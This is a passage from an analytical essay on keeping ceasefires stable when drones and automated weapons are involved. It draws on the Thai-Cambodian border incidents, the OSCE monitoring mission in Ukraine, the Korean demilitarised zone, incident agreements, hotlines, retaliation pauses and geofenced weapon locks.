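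The calculation also assumes that both systems answer every attack. If each ignores a random third of attacks, the chance of reaching the thirtieth reply is about 1 in 190,000. The expected combined strength of all the replies is then only four times that of the original shot, even if each reply is 20% stronger than the last. This total stays finite as long as the growth per reply is below 50%. An army is unlikely to buy a weapon that ignores attacks at random, but a fixed rule could also limit escalation, such as returning fire once and then waiting for a person to decide what to do next.

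Writers on military AI often compare this danger to a stock-market crash. CNAS (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, notes that algorithms have interacted in unexpected ways in financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, described earlier, the Dow Jones index lost about 9% of its value before recovering much of it that afternoon. The comparison is imperfect, but it shows that programs reacting to each other can produce a result none of their owners wanted before anyone understands what is happening. A very short pause can also help. Prices began to recover soon after an automatic halt stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

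But no operator can halt both armies at once, the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. Nobody can undo a missile strike, as the exchanges did when they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Incoming fire also gives the side under fire another reason to shoot, whereas falling prices eventually attract buyers.

### Thailand and Cambodia

Incidents on the Thai-Cambodian border in November 2025 and January 2026 show how people respond when they have time to choose. The two countries dispute parts of their 800-kilometre border, largely because of a map drawn in 1907 under French colonial rule. Five days of fighting in July 2025 killed at least 48 people and displaced about 300,000. Malaysia, China and the United States then brokered a ceasefire, which both prime ministers reinforced with a further agreement in October (Walker, 2025, *What's next after Thailand suspends Cambodia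 ceasefire pact?*).

On 10 November a Thai sergeant on patrol stepped on a landmine and lost his right foot. Thailand suspended the October agreement the same day, before investigating the blast, and halted the planned release of 18 Cambodian prisoners. The Thai defence minister said the military had not yet determined whether the mine was new or left over from an earlier conflict (Taha, 2025, *Thailand suspends Cambodia peace deal after landmine blast*). Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said "everything has to stop until there is clarity", according to Tuoi Tre News.

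Cambodia denied laying new mines. A week later the Thai defence ministry presented evidence that mines along the border were newly planted, and Cambodia denied it again, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. Thailand had some reason for suspicion, because experts who analysed material from the Thai military had found that mines which helped to start the July fighting were probably new, according to a Reuters report cited by Tuoi Tre News. The November blast may therefore have been a deliberate violation, an accident involving an old mine, or something in between, such as a mine that a local unit laid without orders.

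Two days after the blast, troops exchanged fire near a disputed village. Cambodia said Thai soldiers opened fire, killing one person and wounding three. A Thai army spokesman said Cambodian soldiers fired first and that Thai troops took cover and fired warning shots "following rules of engagement". He said calm returned after about ten minutes (RTHK, 2025).

The truce broke down in December. On 7 December, troops fought for about 20 minutes, and each side again said the other had fired first. Thailand said two of its soldiers were hurt and its troops retaliated, while Cambodia said its troops never fired back. The next day, Thailand accused Cambodia of firing in several areas and killing a soldier, and launched air strikes, according to Euronews (2025). Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen urged its forces to show restraint, but added that "the red line for responding has already been set", as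 Island Times reported. Armies can evidently set retaliation rules for people as well as for machines. Three weeks of fighting killed dozens of people and displaced around a million before the two governments agreed a new truce on 27 December.

Ten days into that truce, at 7.40 a.m. on 6 January 2026, Thai troops heard a single shot, and a grenade landed on their side of the border and slightly wounded one soldier, according to The Nation Thailand's *Army warns Cambodia of immediate retaliation after cross-border fire* (2026). This time Thailand contacted the Cambodian side to check the facts and lodged a protest, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Cambodian Forces Firing into Chong Bok Area, Nam Yuen District* (2026). It did not shoot back or suspend anything.

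Cambodia gave more than one explanation. According to the Thai army, Cambodian officers privately told a Thai unit that their men had made an "operational error". In public, Cambodia's defence ministry said that a "pile of garbage" had exploded and injured two Cambodian soldiers, and did not mention a shot into Thailand. RTÉ's *Thailand says Cambodia violated truce with cross-border 'accident'* (2026) gives both accounts. Cambodia later expressed regret and said that an old shell had gone off while soldiers were clearing rubbish. On 12 January the Thai government called the expression of regret a positive development and said that prompt contact between the two capitals and between local units had helped calm the situation, according to its Public Relations Department's *Summary of the Weekly Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation* (2026).

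The explanations did not fully match, but Thailand accepted them as reason enough not to fight. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, with some contrition from Cambodia. The Thai army also warned that it would respond immediately to another incident, which limited how often Cambodia could use the same excuse.

The different responses don't fully explain why one truce failed and the other survived. Four weeks passed between the November mine and the December war, and analysts told Walker that the first truce was already weak because it left the territorial dispute unresolved. In January both countries had just fought a far more destructive war, and the injury was minor. Thailand may also have been more willing to overlook a shot because it was satisfied with its position on the ground. By then Cambodia was demanding that Thai forces leave several areas it claims.

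Automatic retaliation would have changed the January incident more than the November one. In January, an automatic system would have detected a grenade from across the border and a wounded soldier, and it could have fired before anyone made a phone call. After the mine in November, it would have had no target. The danger in November was a political decision made within hours, which slower weapons would not have prevented.

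Later incidents did not end the December truce either. On 24 February another grenade landed near a Thai patrol, which fired a warning shot in response, according to the Thai foreign ministry's *Thailand Calls on Cambodia to Strictly Respect and Adhere to the Joint* (2026). In July, Cambodia accused Thai soldiers of throwing a hand grenade, which Thailand denied. Observers from the regional organisation ASEAN were still visiting the border in October, when Cambodia complained of Thai trenches and barbed wire, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *AOT-KH Visits An Ses Border Area to Observe Post-Ceasefire Situation* (2026).

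### Agreements about incidents

Governments can prevent some mistakes by agreeing in advance how their forces should behave near each other. The usual model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often shadowed each other at close range, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan.

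Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and use agreed signals to show what they were doing. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at the bridges of those ships. Each country had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss complaints, which kept most incidents away from politicians and the press. The agreement set no minimum distances and did not limit anyone's weapons.

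Writers disagree about how much it achieved. Horowitz and Scharre refer to its "perceived success" in reducing the risk of escalation. Horowitz's more recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), says that it lowered the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". It could not stop a navy from causing an incident on purpose, as Soviet warships did in 1988 when they bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

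Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones, uncrewed ships and other autonomous systems. States would agree on how these systems should behave near each other, share information about where they were deploying them in disputed areas, and set up military channels, possibly including a hotline, to deal with incidents. They might also mark autonomous systems with lights or radio signals, or keep them out of certain areas. Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check than rules about code, because the other side can see whether a drone stays behind a line or turns away when challenged, while an inspector can't tell from the outside what software it is running.

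One of Horowitz and Scharre's suggestions is a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only after someone fires at them. A state could announce this policy without waiting for a treaty and suggest that others do the same. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the result could be stable if every state adopted it.

Two systems that never fire first but always return fire are following strict tit-for-tat. This policy is stable only if neither system ever fires by accident or mistakes something harmless for an attack, because one error could start an exchange that neither would end. Limiting the reply would make the policy safer. For example, a system might shoot down an incoming drone but not attack the launcher, or return fire once and then stop.

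States may also decide that following the rules puts their forces at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines. The older laws of naval war required warships to provide for the safety of a captured ship's crew, but a submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack. Attempts to regulate submarines failed in the First World War, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that made drones wait, show lights or stay out of useful areas could fail in the same way if fighting resumed.

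Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He adds that it is hard to convince an enemy that a software accident was unintentional, and that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. The first weeks of a truce fall between peace and war. Both armies are still close together and suspicious, but they have agreed to stop shooting, so they have a truce to protect.

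Agreements can also make incidents less deadly without preventing them. India and China had several agreements about their disputed Himalayan border, but their troops still clashed in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. In the speed calculation, such a limit keeps replies from growing. A truce could allow a system near the line to answer rifle or machine-gun fire in kind but not with artillery, so even a long exchange would remain fairly small.

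No agreement of this kind seems to be in force for autonomous systems, and few people have worked on one. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to study the idea. One participant believed that people had spent more hours thinking about such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

### Hotlines

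Even well-designed rules will not prevent every incident, so commanders need a way to talk when one happens. India and Pakistan have a hotline between the officers who direct their military operations. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks, the Pakistani officer called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each country accused the other of violations that evening, but the shooting died down overnight, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

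The hotline had not prevented the previous four days of fighting, but it let the two armies quickly agree on an exact time for the ceasefire once both governments wanted to stop. Accounts of why they stopped still differ. President Trump takes credit for mediating, while India insists that the two armies settled the matter directly. The officers allowed 85 minutes between the call and the ceasefire. That delay would be riskier with automated systems, which could retaliate 85 times at a rate of one reply a minute.

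An earlier accident shows that a hotline helps only if somebody uses it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. A system programmed to retaliate against any missile from India would have had no information showing that this launch was a mistake.

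Private channels also make it easier to admit errors. Horowitz and Scharre note that officials may feel less pressure to save face there than in public. In January 2026, according to the Thai army, Cambodian officers gave a Thai unit a franker explanation than their defence ministry gave the press. A government with only public statements to go on might have treated the ministry's story about garbage as a refusal to take responsibility.

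A launcher that fired without an order could automatically notify the other side within seconds that the shot was a mistake. But a real attacker could send the same message to delay a response, so the message alone would prove little. The message would be more convincing if the sender also did something an attacker would avoid, such as switching off the radar that guides its guns or accepting one return shot without firing back.

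### Pauses before retaliation

A hotline is useful only if the forces wait for the call to finish. The simplest solution is a mandatory pause, in which weapons may shoot down incoming missiles and drones but may not fire at the people or launchers on the other side until a person approves. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026) similarly recommends keeping a human in the decision loop for any system in a demilitarised zone that can use force. Bosack, a former official of the UN Command's armistice commission in Korea, warns that armed robots in the Korean zone could fire because of a mechanical fault.

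Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee a long pause before retaliation. In the Israeli case described earlier, officers reportedly often approved targets in under 20 seconds. An agreement would need to set a minimum delay and require the officer to contact the other side before approving retaliation, unless the attack was still going on.

An obvious objection is that waiting helps a real attacker. Suppose A holds 60% of the province in peacetime and would hold 45% on average after a war, a loss of 15 points. If A retaliates immediately for an accident, there is a 40% chance that the war will resume, so its expected loss is 6 points. If the attack is real, A loses another 3 points by waiting half an hour. A should then wait unless it thinks the probability of a real attack is above two-thirds. But if B could use that half hour to destroy A's air defences, and A would lose 30 points as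 a result, A should retaliate immediately whenever the probability is above one in six, so it could be rational for A to fire even when the incident was probably an accident.

Waiting also gives A information. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that a shot is the start of a real attack. More shots follow within ten minutes in 90% of real attacks, but in only 5% of accidents. If ten minutes pass quietly, A can lower its estimate from 20% to about 3%. If the firing continues, A should raise its estimate to about 82%, which is enough to justify retaliating in the first version of the example. If A's machines return fire at once, A loses this information, because B's next shot may only be a reply.

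Delayed retaliation can still deter an attack. If B expects the same retaliation half an hour later, it benefits from the pause only through what it can gain in that time. Two armies could therefore make a pause safer by moving artillery and missiles back from the line, spreading out their air defences and letting interceptors work automatically. They could also exempt large attacks from the pause, for example by requiring approval before answering a few shells but allowing an immediate response to 50 missiles. B could then keep its attacks just below the limit, but it would gain less from each one, and A could still retaliate after the pause.

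An automatic threat can deter small violations, such as the seizure of a village in the earlier example, because nobody can call it off. A pause that lets someone cancel the retaliation weakens that deterrent, and no exemption removes this drawback. A government has to weigh the villages it might lose because of the pause against the wars it might start by mistake without one.

Pauses may also encourage people to rush. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if they fell by 7%. Both halts took effect on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. One explanation was that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. An attacker who knows when an enemy's pause ends may likewise rush to do as much damage as possible before then, so the pause needs to end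 as soon as the attack is clearly real.

The side that most needs a pause before retaliating may be the least willing to accept one. Horowitz argues that states unsure whether their nuclear forces would survive a first strike may prefer automatic triggers despite the risks. After a truce, the same reasoning applies to a weaker army, which may fear losing its few guns before a person can approve firing them. It might accept a pause if the stronger side moved its heavy weapons back first, or if it could hide or protect enough of its own guns to fire back half an hour later.

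## Monitoring a ceasefire with drones, sensors and AI

A pause before retaliation is useful only if somebody uses it to find out what happened. Ceasefire monitors have traditionally investigated by patrolling, talking to local people and examining craters. Cameras, drones and ground sensors now let them watch more territory, including minefields and places they can't reach at night, and AI can sort through the recordings. But better records do not make a truce hold unless the parties believe them and somebody acts on them.

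### Which terms make a ceasefire last

In *Peace Time*, Fortna studied how long peace lasted after wars between states in the second half of the twentieth century. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war will resume in a given period between states that are still at peace, and compared that risk for ceasefires with and without particular terms. After allowing for other influences, such as how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were, Fortna still found that peace lasted longer when the agreement included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers or joint commissions to settle disputes.

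Bosack cites this research for the estimate that a demilitarised zone can reduce the risk of renewed war by 90%. If two former enemies had a 10% chance of going back to war each year, they would have a 65% chance of doing so within ten years. A 90% reduction would lower the yearly risk to 1% and the ten-year risk to about 10%.

If states signed strong ceasefire agreements mainly when peace was likely anyway, those agreements would look more effective than they are. But Fortna found that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace when it was hardest to keep, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result. The estimate is still rough because it rests on a few dozen wars, and it may not apply to civil wars.

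It also comes from a period before cheap drones. A demilitarised zone keeps armies too far apart to surprise each other or shoot each other by accident. The Korean zone is 4 kilometres wide, which is enough to separate riflemen, but even a drone on a 10-kilometre cable could cross it. To get the same protection today, the parties would need a much wider zone or a way to know what was flying over it.

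### From a sensor reading to an accepted finding

To settle an argument about an incident, monitors have to detect it, work out what it was, establish who caused it and get both parties to accept the answer. Technology helps most with detecting the incident and least with getting the parties to accept the answer.

*Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes several ways to detect ceasefire violations in Ukraine. One uses microphones and seismometers to pick up the small vibrations that explosions send through the air and the ground, as the network that monitors the nuclear test ban already does. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so if the sound of a blast reaches one microphone two seconds before another, the blast was about 680 metres closer to the first. With several microphones and accurate clocks, monitors can place the blast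 on a map. Such a system could give basic coverage of the whole conflict zone, including areas that no camera covers.

The monitors then have to decide whether the event was a violation. A loud bang could be a shell, thunder or a team blowing up old mines. Bosack notes that North Korean soldiers in the Korean zone sometimes do manual labour, and that their axes can look like guns on a thermal camera.

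Software that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it sorts 10,000 events a day, 20 of which are violations, and flags 95% of the violations and 1% of the harmless events. It will catch 19 violations but also flag about 100 harmless events, so only about one alert in six will be real.

The software would still greatly help human monitors, who would have 119 recordings to check instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, three people could do that in a working day. But an army that connected the same software to its guns would retaliate against about 100 harmless events a day.

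The number of alerts is also a poor guide to whether a truce is improving. If violations fell from 20 a day to 2, alerts would fall only from 119 to 102, and the share of false alerts would rise to 98%.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts. If a camera with the same error rates checks every alert from the microphones, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, about 18 violations and one false alert will remain. But some events cause false alerts from both sensors. If mine clearance causes a fifth of the false alerts, the camera will detect the same explosions as the microphones, and about 21 false alerts will remain. The parties could prevent many of these by telling the monitors when and where they plan to blow up mines.

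Monitors' ability to establish who was responsible for an incident depends heavily on how far apart the armies are. Suppose the sensors can locate a gun to within 500 metres. If the trenches are 300 metres apart, the monitors can't tell which side fired. If the armies have pulled back to opposite edges of a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide, the monitors can tell from the same reading. A buffer zone therefore makes it easier to assign blame for incidents, and it also makes them rarer.

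Drones take away some of this advantage. Where a drone explodes reveals little about where it took off, and both armies may use the same model. Kemp warns that cheap drones could let the parties or rogue groups stage false-flag attacks, which make the other side look responsible. Radar might trace a drone back to its launch site, but it may not detect a small, low-flying drone until it is close to its target. Finding the launch site would still not show whether anyone in authority ordered the attack.

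Finally, the parties have to accept the finding. A government would find it harder to dismiss evidence that its own officer helped to collect. Kemp recommends a joint military commission in which both sides follow up violations, preferably with help from outsiders. They would first have to agree on what counts as a violation, because they could not report every burst of rifle fire along a long front. After a serious incident, the commission could send up a drone, or it could send a representative of each side to the scene with a neutral monitor, known as "three-in-a-jeep".

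### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and Ukraine, sent civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. They were soon watching a ceasefire in the east between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists. The Minsk 2 Agreement of February 2015 called on the OSCE to monitor the truce and the withdrawal of heavy weapons with "all technical equipment necessary", including satellites, drones and radar.

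The equipment filled gaps in the monitors' patrols. Mines made many roads dangerous, and one killed a paramedic with the mission in April 2017. Much of the shooting happened at night, when the monitors did not patrol. Their cameras recorded explosions, muzzle flashes and projectiles in flight, and their drones photographed tanks and artillery in areas where the agreement banned them.

The mission recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 300,000 in 2019. It counted individual explosions and bursts of fire, so these figures can't be compared with the counts the two armies published in 2026. The mission's totals also depended on where the monitors and cameras were, since a new camera could raise the total without any increase in shooting.

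Combatants shot at the cameras and drones and interfered with the drones' signals. In October 2018 the mission lost contact with a long-range drone while following a convoy of trucks at night near the Russian border. Kemp suggests that the parties were trying to blind outside observers. According to research Kemp cites, combatants often expect less serious consequences for attacking a monitor's equipment than for obstructing human monitors, and such attacks also let them test how a mission will react. That expectation fits the wargames described earlier, in which officers responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew.

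The parties also worried that monitoring was a cover for spying. This is hard to rule out, because a video that shows a forbidden gun also shows the location the enemy needs to attack it. Even a completely impartial monitoring mission may collect information that helps one side more than the other.

Recording hundreds of thousands of violations did not bring compliance. Alexander Hug, the mission's former deputy head, later wrote in a study that Kemp quotes that "more information does not automatically lead to greater compliance" without an agreed way to assign responsibility and follow up. The mission's public reports generally listed violations without naming the side responsible, so each party could pick out the entries that seemed to incriminate the other, or accuse the monitors of bias. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers was supposed to help resolve incidents, but Russia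 withdrew its officers in December 2017.

The reports probably told the combatants little they didn't already know, since a soldier in a trench usually has a good idea of who is shelling it. Foreign diplomats learned the most from them, and the reports could change the parties' behaviour only if foreign governments were prepared to punish violations. Monitoring reduces uncertainty about what the other side is doing, but it does not by itself remove either side's reasons for violating the ceasefire.

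In July 2020 the parties agreed on extra measures. They banned flights by their own drones, promised to discipline soldiers who broke the ceasefire and set out how to coordinate their response to violations. Recorded ceasefire violations fell sharply for several months and then increased again. The 2021 total was about 94,000, less than a third of the 2019 figure. The monitors had already been watching the front for years, so a change in orders probably explains more of the fall than surveillance does. The mission ended in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion.

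### Proposals for a longer front

A ceasefire in the present war would cover far more ground. Kemp expects a line of contact more than 1,000 kilometres long, with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. The buffer zone would be about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly 16 times the area of the Korean zone. Monitors would also have to check that heavy weapons stayed out of areas well behind the front.

Kemp proposes several layers of equipment. Satellites and long-range drones would watch the areas behind the lines. Radar, ground sensors and cameras on masts or tethered balloons would cover the buffer zone, and patrols would carry small drones in their vehicles. Sensors around weapon stores would raise an alarm if anyone removed a gun. The UN has often marked withdrawal lines with painted barrels, but under Kemp's proposal the markers could carry lights and cameras.

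Small drones alone could not monitor the whole buffer zone. A quadcopter with a range of 5 kilometres can cover about 10 kilometres of front from one launch site, so 1,000 kilometres would need 100 sites. If each flight lasted half an hour, keeping one drone in the air at every site would take 4,800 flights a day, and the drones would still reach only a third of the way across the zone. Long-range drones can stay up for 20 hours or more, so monitors would need far fewer of them, but each would be a bigger loss if shot down.

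RAND's *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (2025) divides monitoring by geography. The northern borders with Belarus and Russia, the conflict line, the coast and the Dnipro river each need different equipment, and the report concludes that no single type of remote sensor would work everywhere. Kemp adds that the conflict line may need outside monitors while other sectors may not. UNIDIR's *Exploring the use of technology for remote ceasefire monitoring and verification* (2022) covers ceasefires in general.

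The three works recommend a similar mix of sensors, but Kemp relies on the other two for descriptions of the equipment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Past missions provide better evidence that such sensors work. ZIF, Germany's centre for international peace operations, notes that UN peacekeepers have used cameras with motion sensors to watch the buffer zone in Cyprus, and radar, tethered balloons and drones in Mali. Neither mission had to operate between two armies as practised at jamming and shooting down drones as Russia's and Ukraine's now are.

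Equipment has occasionally replaced people. In 2022, remote-controlled cameras took over from international observers on Tiran, a small island in the Red Sea. Kemp asks whether the same could work on islands in the Black Sea or along the Dnipro. But the observers on Tiran were there under a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that was more than 40 years old, so there was much less for the cameras to prevent than there would be in Ukraine.

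Kemp doesn't think technology can replace human monitors in Ukraine. People have to repair the equipment, interpret what it records and negotiate access with local commanders. They also have to reassure civilians who have lived under drone attack and may not welcome monitoring drones. Kemp wants findings from sensors and from people to carry equal weight, because a party might otherwise refuse to answer for violations that no camera recorded.

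The parties would have to agree to all of this. Kemp suggests that a government that rejects advanced sensors should accept more human monitors, and one that wants fewer monitors should accept more sensors. Accepting close surveillance would also be a credible signal that a government meant to comply, because one that planned to cheat would be more likely to get caught. Each side also has a selfish reason to put sensors on its own side of the line, since sensors there are most likely to detect the other side's violations.

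### The Korean demilitarised zone

South Korea is already automating the monitoring of a ceasefire line. The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas is 240 kilometres long and contains mountains, dense forest and an estimated two million mines and unexploded shells. Soldiers and thousands of cameras watch the southern side. But South Korea's population is shrinking, and its armed forces have fallen to about 450,000 people, so the government wants machines to do more of the watching.

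Bosack describes a plan with three phases. In the first, the army adds drones, ground robots and remotely controlled gun stations to the troops in the zone. It has installed remotely fired heavy machine guns and grenade launchers and has begun using AI to recognise people and objects on camera. It is also considering armed drones. In the second phase, most soldiers leave the zone and run the machines from a base further back. In the third, the machines operate by themselves and people step in only when there is a problem.

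The plan does not directly address five dilemmas that Bosack thinks any automated demilitarised zone will face. The legal dilemma is that an old agreement may not mention the new machines. The 1953 armistice, for example, has no rules for uncrewed systems. South Korea can send in a robot if the parties read the armistice as permitting everything it does not forbid, but doing so is a violation if they read it as forbidding everything it does not permit.

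North Koreans sometimes cross the zone to defect, and Bosack's moral dilemma is that a system could mistake a defector for an attacker and kill them. The technological dilemma is that neither military nor commercial products suit the job. Armies buy surveillance systems to find targets in a war, but monitoring a truce requires patience and restraint. Companies do not design commercial products for use in minefields.

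The practical dilemma covers breakdowns, maintenance and software updates. A drone that loses its radio link may drift across the boundary, and a "runaway gun" keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger, until it runs out of ammunition or somebody cuts off the supply. The security dilemma arises because each side tends to assume the worst about the other's new equipment. If South Korea brings in robots, North Korea may respond with more of its own, leaving both less safe.

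Monitoring a ceasefire may reveal little about intentions, as an exchange of fire between the two Koreas showed on 3 May 2020. North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post. The South Koreans tried to reply with a remotely controlled gun, which failed to fire, and then used other weapons. The UN Command, which oversees the armistice on the southern side, found that both Koreas had violated it. The monitors had detected the shots and knew where they came from, but the UN Command could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose, which mattered most for deciding how to respond.

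A 2018 military agreement barred the two Koreas from flying drones within 10 kilometres of the boundary in the west or 15 kilometres in the east. Both sides have since abandoned the agreement. South Korea's automation plans did not fit these limits anyway, and Bosack reports that South Korea has not discussed the use of drones in the zone with North Korea.

North Korea flew drones into the South's airspace in 2014 and 2017, before the agreement, and again in 2022, when South Korea responded by sending its own drones north. The UN Command found that both sides had broken the armistice. According to Bosack, the South Korean government sent drones to drop leaflets on Pyongyang in October 2024, and North Korea accused the South of further flights in January 2026. Given this history, North Korea would probably treat even an unarmed monitoring drone as a threat.

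Bosack recommends human control over any machine that is armed or can move, but would allow fixed, unarmed surveillance equipment to work autonomously. South Korea's first phase could meet this standard, but the third could not, at least if its armed machines operate by themselves. Bosack also advises the parties to say openly which systems they are using and why, and to use them in a regular pattern so that an unusual flight stands out.

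### Writing drones into a ceasefire

Ceasefire agreements have covered drones since at least 2014. That September, an annex to the first Minsk agreement banned all drones from the conflict area except those of the OSCE mission, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine*. The rule was simple, because any drone that didn't belong to the monitors was a violation. But the parties kept flying drones, and the mission had no power to stop them.

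Drones have since become much more common and more dangerous. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), which UNIDIR published in November, sets out the problems drones cause for ceasefires and practical options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. The earlier agreements and Kemp's proposals show what ceasefire terms on drones have to settle.

The ceasefire text must first say where drones may not fly. Kemp would ideally ban both armies' drones from the buffer zone, but also mentions a ban only below an agreed altitude, such as 3,000 metres. This narrower ban would keep out the small attack drones that do most of the damage at the front while allowing high-altitude surveillance. It would be harder to enforce than a full ban, because monitors would have to measure a drone's altitude as well as detect it.

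A ban on flights over the zone does not cover drones waiting just outside it. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour could cross a 15-kilometre buffer in nine minutes. The 2018 Korean limits dealt with this problem better because they applied to a wide strip on each side of the boundary. Negotiators could also restrict launch sites or stocks of drones near the line, but small drones are easy to hide in a shed or a car.

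A ceasefire that bans only armed drones would be difficult to enforce. Soldiers can attach a grenade to an ordinary camera drone in minutes, and an observer on the ground may not see the difference. Even an unarmed drone can find targets for artillery. A complete ban is easier to monitor, but it stops each army from watching the other with its own drones, so each has to rely on the monitors for warning of an attack.

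The monitors' drones need protection. Kemp suggests giving them distinctive colours and radio transponders, and requiring both armies to move air defences and jammers far enough back that they can't threaten the drones. This is a lot to ask of an army that fears a sudden attack, because those weapons also protect it from enemy drones. Kemp also wants the agreement to treat an attack on monitoring equipment as a ceasefire violation. Otherwise the parties can obstruct the monitors without technically breaking the truce.

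Radio rules could help distinguish authorised drones from intruders. Monitors would get a few reserved channels, and receivers along the zone would detect other drone signals. Each authorised drone could also broadcast a frequently changing digital signature that both parties could check. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm, but the alarm would not show who had sent the drone.

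This system's radio receivers couldn't detect a fibre-optic drone, and monitors couldn't jam it, because it doesn't need a radio link. Monitors would have to find it by radar or camera. Kemp suggests that monitors may need nets, interceptor drones and anti-drone guns to protect themselves, though they are unlikely to have authority to shoot down drones across the whole zone.

The agreement should also say what happens after a drone crosses the line by mistake. Negotiators could include the limited reply and quick admission of error described in the previous section, so that an army that lost control of a drone would have an agreed way to show that this had happened.

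### Data ownership and fabricated evidence

Whoever controls the recordings can influence which violations come to light. Kemp wants both parties to have equal access to them through a shared centre, possibly in a third country, where outsiders would help to analyse them. Under the Black Sea grain deal of 2022, representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN registered and monitored ships through a joint centre. This shows that Russia and Ukraine can run such a body together during a war, although the deal lasted only about a year.

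Equal access affects the two sides differently. Suppose a drone films the positions of both armies, and A has enough artillery to attack what it sees while B does not. Giving both the same live video would help A more. The centre could delay the video, blur everything outside the place of an incident or release only its findings. But each of these steps requires the parties to put more trust in the people running the centre.

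The people who fly a monitoring mission's drones may not all work for the mission. The company that made the OSCE's long-range drones also supplied their pilots, and Kemp expects a new mission to need similar help from contractors or military units. A ceasefire agreement would have to specify who may keep copies of the drones' recordings and what happens to them if the war resumes. Otherwise, either side could suspect that the recordings would end up with its enemy's air force.

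A party might also hack the system to hide its own violations or fake violations by the other side. Kemp recommends digital watermarks and a documented chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled a file. A camera can also sign each recording with a secret key, so that the signature no longer matches if even one pixel is changed. Kemp adds that blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter without the other holders noticing, could increase confidence in the data.

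These methods show whether a recording has changed since the camera made it, but not whether the scene it shows was real. Soldiers could fire at their own empty trench and let a camera record the explosion, or turn the camera away before an attack. The shared record would then be unaltered but misleading. Monitors can reduce this risk by comparing camera footage with data from acoustic sensors and sending people to examine the site, because an incident is harder to stage for several independent sources than for one.

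Good fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. If a genuine video shows a government's soldiers breaking the truce, the government can call it AI-generated, and many of its supporters may believe that. Signatures are most useful against such denials if both parties tested the cameras and accepted the method before the incident. If the monitors introduce a new authentication method afterwards, the accused side can reject that too.

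Hacking the monitors would damage a truce even if nobody fired a shot. Yet Kemp thinks limits on offensive cyber operations should probably stay out of the main ceasefire agreement, because compliance would be very hard to monitor and a few rogue hackers could bring down the truce. Violations of a much narrower ban, on interfering with the monitors' own computers, would be easier to find because the monitors could inspect those machines themselves rather than watch every network in both countries.

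## Building ceasefire terms into the weapons themselves

A machine-enforceable ceasefire would write the terms of the truce into weapons or their networks, so that a technical lock blocks a prohibited attack even if a crew orders it. This would prevent some violations, whereas monitors usually record them after they happen. No ceasefire appears to have worked this way so far, but governments and companies have built similar locks for other purposes. Their experience shows who accepts such limits and how long the limits last.

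### From a written term to a blocked attack

Suppose two armies agree that no attack drone may strike anything within 15 kilometres of the front for 32 hours from 4 p.m. on Saturday. Engineers first have to turn this into data: coordinates for the edge of the zone, start and end times on an agreed clock, and a list of the weapons covered. A computer can compare a drone's position with a map, but some common ceasefire terms, such as "hostile acts" and "provocations", can't be turned into data this way because they have no coordinates.

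Patell and Guest make a similar point about active shields, the defensive weapons described earlier. These would have to determine who had attacked whom, while a geofence, a limit based on location, only has to establish where the weapon is. A simple rule is easier to agree on because each side has a reason to argue for conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

Even location can be faked, since both armies in Ukraine jam and falsify satellite navigation signals. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 830 metres in 30 seconds, so if it lost its position for that long, it could cross a boundary without the lock detecting it. Negotiators could add a margin to the zone, or require the lock to treat a drone that has lost its position as if it were inside the zone.

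Headquarters then sends the terms to its weapons with a digital signature, like those that could protect the monitors' recordings, so that the weapons can reject forgeries. A serial number and an expiry date let them also reject an old order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. Phone makers use the same method so that their phones install only genuine updates.

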